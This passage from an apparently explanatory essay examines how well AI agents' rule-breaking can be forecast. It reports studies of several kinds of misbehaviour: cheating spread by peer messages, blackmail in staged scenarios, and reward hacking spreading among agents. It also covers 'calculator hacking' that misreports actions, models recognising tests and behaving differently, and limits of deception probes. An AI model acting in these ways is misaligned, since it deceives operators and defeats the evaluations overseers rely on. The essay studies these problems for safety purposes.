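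They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for large ψ

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger deployment.

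The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases.

A second set of experiments, by Jones and colleagues, is closer to rule-breaking by agents. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast what share of the prompts would make the misaligned answer the more likely one, using only small samples that contained no such prompts. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores was off by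 a factor of more than 10,000. They warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

With an error of that size, an estimate of 30 instigators could mean anywhere from about three to 330. This matters in a population of 30,000 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, because the margin of 0.34 points amounts to only about 100 agents. The error would not matter if moving the others took 1,500 instigators.

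The method also assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that people may use a model in new ways. The method can therefore extrapolate from a few situations to many of the same kind, but not to a new kind.

### Precise measurements of the wrong situation

Researchers can use thousands of trials to measure very precisely how often an AI system joins in during a staged situation, but more trials of the same test do not show whether it would join in at the same rate in a real one.

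*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) comes close to measuring a threshold in AI agents. Its agents worked on tasks where they could cheat, and each had a peer that stayed silent, sent a deviant message or sent an honest one. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent peer | Deviant peer | Honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 78.3% | 98.3% | 45.0% |
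| Alibaba's Qwen | 78.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| All models together | 62.9% | 66.2% | 55.7% |

A single message moved DeepSeek's cheating rate by 20 percentage points in one direction or 33 in the other. The figures combined across models don't describe any single model. Qwen's changes were too small to be statistically significant on their own, and judging by the percentages, each group seems to have had only about 60 agents. If so, even the observed rate of zero for each Claude model rules out only true cheating rates above about 5%.

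These results don't show where the threshold is, because it is unclear what participation level one deviant peer represents. That peer is 100% of the others if the agent has only one peer, but almost 0% if the agent knows of 30,000. Finding the threshold would take an experiment that varied how many peers had cheated, and the answer might still depend on what the peers wrote.

Small changes to a prompt can also move a measured rate by several percentage points. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a model in a staged scenario where it could commit blackmail. With one of four goals in the system prompt, which normally carries the operator's instructions, the model committed blackmail in 42 of 240 trials (17.5%). With the same goals in a tagged section of the prompt, it did so in 23 of 240 (9.6%). Only one goal, to put results over ethics, clearly raised the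 rate above the level with no goal, and only when it was in the system prompt.

The eight-point difference is more than six times the margin for the crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13. To predict blackmail, a forecaster would need to know where the real operator would put the goal. Testing both versions thousands of times would give a precise rate for each but wouldn't show which one applied.

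### Tests that models recognise

A model may also detect that a trial is staged. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real conversations. In alignment tests, 1.2% to 26.8% of the model's responses contained reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

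Other models can tell the difference too, though less reliably. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked them to sort the tests from the real conversations. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company with closed models did best.

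Li and colleagues found that evaluation-awareness questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Every judge model, whichever company made it, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of spoken awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs that involved scheming. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's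 alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a measurement only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it.

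*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker, without mentioning tests, when it takes a situation to be a test. Adding one sentence saying the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero. A sentence saying the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test.

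In the blackmail scenario of *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, telling a model that the company mailbox was live made no clear difference. The blackmail rate was 13 in 120 without the statement and 8, 13 or 20 in 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt it appeared. With so few trials, the result of 20 in 120 is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 14. Measuring the effect to within one point would take about 7,400 trials of each version of the prompt.

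Test awareness could badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the trials as tests and never joins in those, but joins at its true rate q in the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − w) × q. If w is 80% and the true rate is 6%, the forecaster will measure 1.2%, and 2,200 trials are enough to estimate that figure to within half a percentage point. Dividing by 1 − w recovers the true rate, but the result is very sensitive to w. If w is 90% instead of 80%, the same measured 1.2% implies a true rate of 12%.

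Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse in a test, because it has worked out that a simulated action harms no one. Real harm can still occur during a test, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using real conversations. They cut off conversations with an older model after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. After the new model's release, they compared how often it had misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved in real use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series. Rates of evaluation awareness in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

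Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their simulation and the live system, which they say engineers can probably fix. If the simulation had matched the live system perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

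They also found that the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates also drifted while a single version was in use, often by more than they changed between versions. Some of this drift may come from updates to the system prompt. A measured threshold can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

A forecast can tolerate errors like these only if its margin is large enough. If a population's thresholds have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, only about 2.1% are willing to join when participation is 14.8%. The forecast of no cascade would hold unless the true joining rate there were seven times the estimate, so a fivefold error would not change it. If the standard deviation is 11 points, 5.4% are willing to join when participation is 7.3%, and the forecast fails if the true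 rate is more than 1.35 times the estimate.

Williams and colleagues studied much rarer behaviour than this, and forecasts of a common behaviour may have smaller errors relative to its rate. But they had the advantage of starting from real conversations. They caution that their results don't show that forecasts would be accurate when a model gains sharply new abilities.

### Reading thresholds from inside a model

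If a model's behaviour in tests can be misleading, a researcher might examine its internal workings. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to find a direction in these activations that separates, for example, honest replies from deceptive ones.

Heidari and colleagues built probes for evaluation awareness in six open-weight models. They contrasted 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, then tested whether the resulting direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions. At the best layer of every model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7. They also had another model judge how much awareness of a test each reply showed. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with these judgments (below 0.19), and in four of the six models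 the probe's best correlation was no higher than a random direction's.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 is far from reliable. If its scores for the two kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between their peaks misclassifies about 35% of each kind.

Instigators would be hard to count even with a much better probe. On the same assumptions, a probe that detected an intention to break a rule with an AUROC of 0.9 would misclassify 18% of agents. In a population of 30,000 with 30 instigators, it would find about 25 of them and raise about 5,500 false alarms. The forecaster could subtract the expected false alarms, but an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would change the estimated share of instigators by about 1.6 points, or 470 agents.

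Probes may also fail on behaviour they were not built for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes for deception and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked. The best single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 in AUROC, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The paper recommends matching probes to the types of deception an organisation expects, but a forecaster may not know which types to expect in an unprecedented crisis.

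Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding an internal direction to its activations while it writes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the share of derailed replies rose steadily from 0% with the strongest push against derailing, to 40% with no push, to 86% with the strongest push towards it. The result looks like a threshold curve with the strength of the push in place of the participation level. Converting one into the other would require knowing how far each additional joiner in the text moves the activations in that direction. The experiment involved no other agents, so it did not measure this.

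A probe measures a model's internal state as it processes a particular text, but a threshold is a disposition that concerns texts the model may never have processed. A copy's activations while it fixes a bug need not reveal what it would do if 5% of its peers had broken a rule. A researcher can show the copy a text in which 5% of its peers have done so and read its activations then, but this again requires a staged situation that resembles the real one.

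Probes would be more useful for checking the staged situation than for replacing it. If a probe could identify the trials the model had recognised as tests, a forecaster could compare the joining rate in those trials with the rate in the others. With an AUROC a little above 0.7, the probe would put many recognised trials in the wrong group, which would make any difference look smaller than it is.

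### The case against forecasting, and its weak points

The difficulties described so far amount to an argument that nobody can guarantee a forecast of how AI systems would behave in an unprecedented crisis:

1. A forecast is certain to hold only if the total error in the measured joining rates is smaller than the margin.
2. Repeating a test removes random error but leaves bias.
3. Nobody can check beforehand how biased a test is for a crisis that has no precedent.
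4. The margin comes from the same measurements, so whatever distorts them distorts the margin too.

The conclusion follows if all four claims are true, but it is narrower than it may seem, and each claim has a good objection.

**The margin may be very large.** Bias in the tests undermines a forecast only when it could be as large as the margin. In the population with a standard deviation of 5, the forecast of calm would hold even if the tests understated the joining rate by a factor of five. A forecaster of calm also needs only an upper limit on that rate. They could look for the wording, goal and peer messages that produce the most joining, and check that the rate still stays below the participation level that the copies see.

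This is the strongest of the four objections, and it probably succeeds for behaviour that copies almost never join in. But the search covers only situations that somebody has thought of. Before July 2026, few testers would have tried convincing agents that their scorer read transcripts and then posting a method for breaking into another company. Because copies share their weights, a situation that the search missed could affect most of them at once.

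A bias that differs from one scenario to the next behaves like random error and can average out over many scenarios. Suppose that a scenario's wording and setting shift its joining rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of eight points. An average over 64 independently designed scenarios would then have a standard error of one point. Running one scenario 64 times would not have the same effect, because every trial would share the same bias.

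But averaging does not remove a bias that all the scenarios share, such as one caused by their being recognisable as tests. In Williams and colleagues' study, every kind of traditional test was recognisable as a test almost every time. The average would also be the wrong figure for a particular crisis, which is a single situation with its own joining rate.

**Forecasters can test a model close to the event, or simulate the event.** Once a crisis has begun, forecasters usually have some precedent to work from. Copies of a model can run in parallel, so 2,200 trials need take little longer than one. A forecaster who learned what had changed could test the same model on the new situation within hours. Williams and colleagues' method suggests a realistic test, in which the forecaster would take the actual texts of agents at work, add a message showing that some share of the others had joined,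 and see what the copies did next.

For agents that use tools, another model would have to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave the simulating model access to past tool calls, the relevant code and read-only network services. Its results were so realistic that a model trying to pick out the real one chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. When the simulating model had fewer of these resources, that happened 11.6% of the time.

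The difficulty is measuring thresholds quickly enough. The Hugging Face attack drew in most of the active agents within hours. A forecaster would have had to find the message board, understand what the posted method had changed, and finish testing before most of the agents had read about the method.

Researchers can also run populations of agents in advance and watch what spreads, without measuring any thresholds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) did this with groups of released models instructed not to cheat on tests. Cheating emerged anyway and spread between agents. A warning from an honest agent reduced it, but most agents still cheated after a warning if the group's record already showed the cheat as accepted.

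In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents in small groups chose how many tokens to contribute for everybody's benefit. Qwen contributed nothing when left to itself, but four Claude agents kept a group with one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation for 20 rounds, with nobody enforcing the rules. Cooperation did not hold with two defectors and no enforcer. The experiment found that group's tipping point by testing different numbers of defectors.

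Testing agents together in a staged population captures effects that separate trials miss, such as the order of messages and the methods agents pass to one another. But a group of five is very unlikely to reveal a tendency that appears in one agent in 10,000, and the agents may recognise this kind of test too. It also takes many repetitions to measure how likely a cascade is. If one occurs in a tenth of staged episodes, estimating that probability to within five percentage points takes about 140 episodes, each of which may involve thousands of agents.

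A forecaster who can't guarantee an outcome can still use an estimated margin to give a probability. Suppose a forecast of calm has an estimated margin of 1.9 points, and experience suggests that the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points. The chance that the true rate is high enough for a cascade is then about 17%, which already accounts for error in the estimated margin.

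The chance depends heavily on the size of past errors. It would be about 3% with a standard deviation of one point and about 32% with four points. Williams and colleagues show how to measure that size by fixing forecasts before a release and then publishing how far off they were. Forecasters could keep the same kind of record for cascades in staged groups and small real incidents, and check whether about one in six of the groups they gave a 17% chance actually cascaded.

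However, the forecaster would have to guess how much larger the errors might be in a crisis unlike any in the record. Kuran's argument about revolutions has the same problem, since people's hidden preferences become visible only once the revolution has begun. The problem is smaller for AI systems because their weights are available for testing beforehand. The forecaster can see how a model responds to a new situation before a crisis, but only if the forecaster thinks to test that situation.
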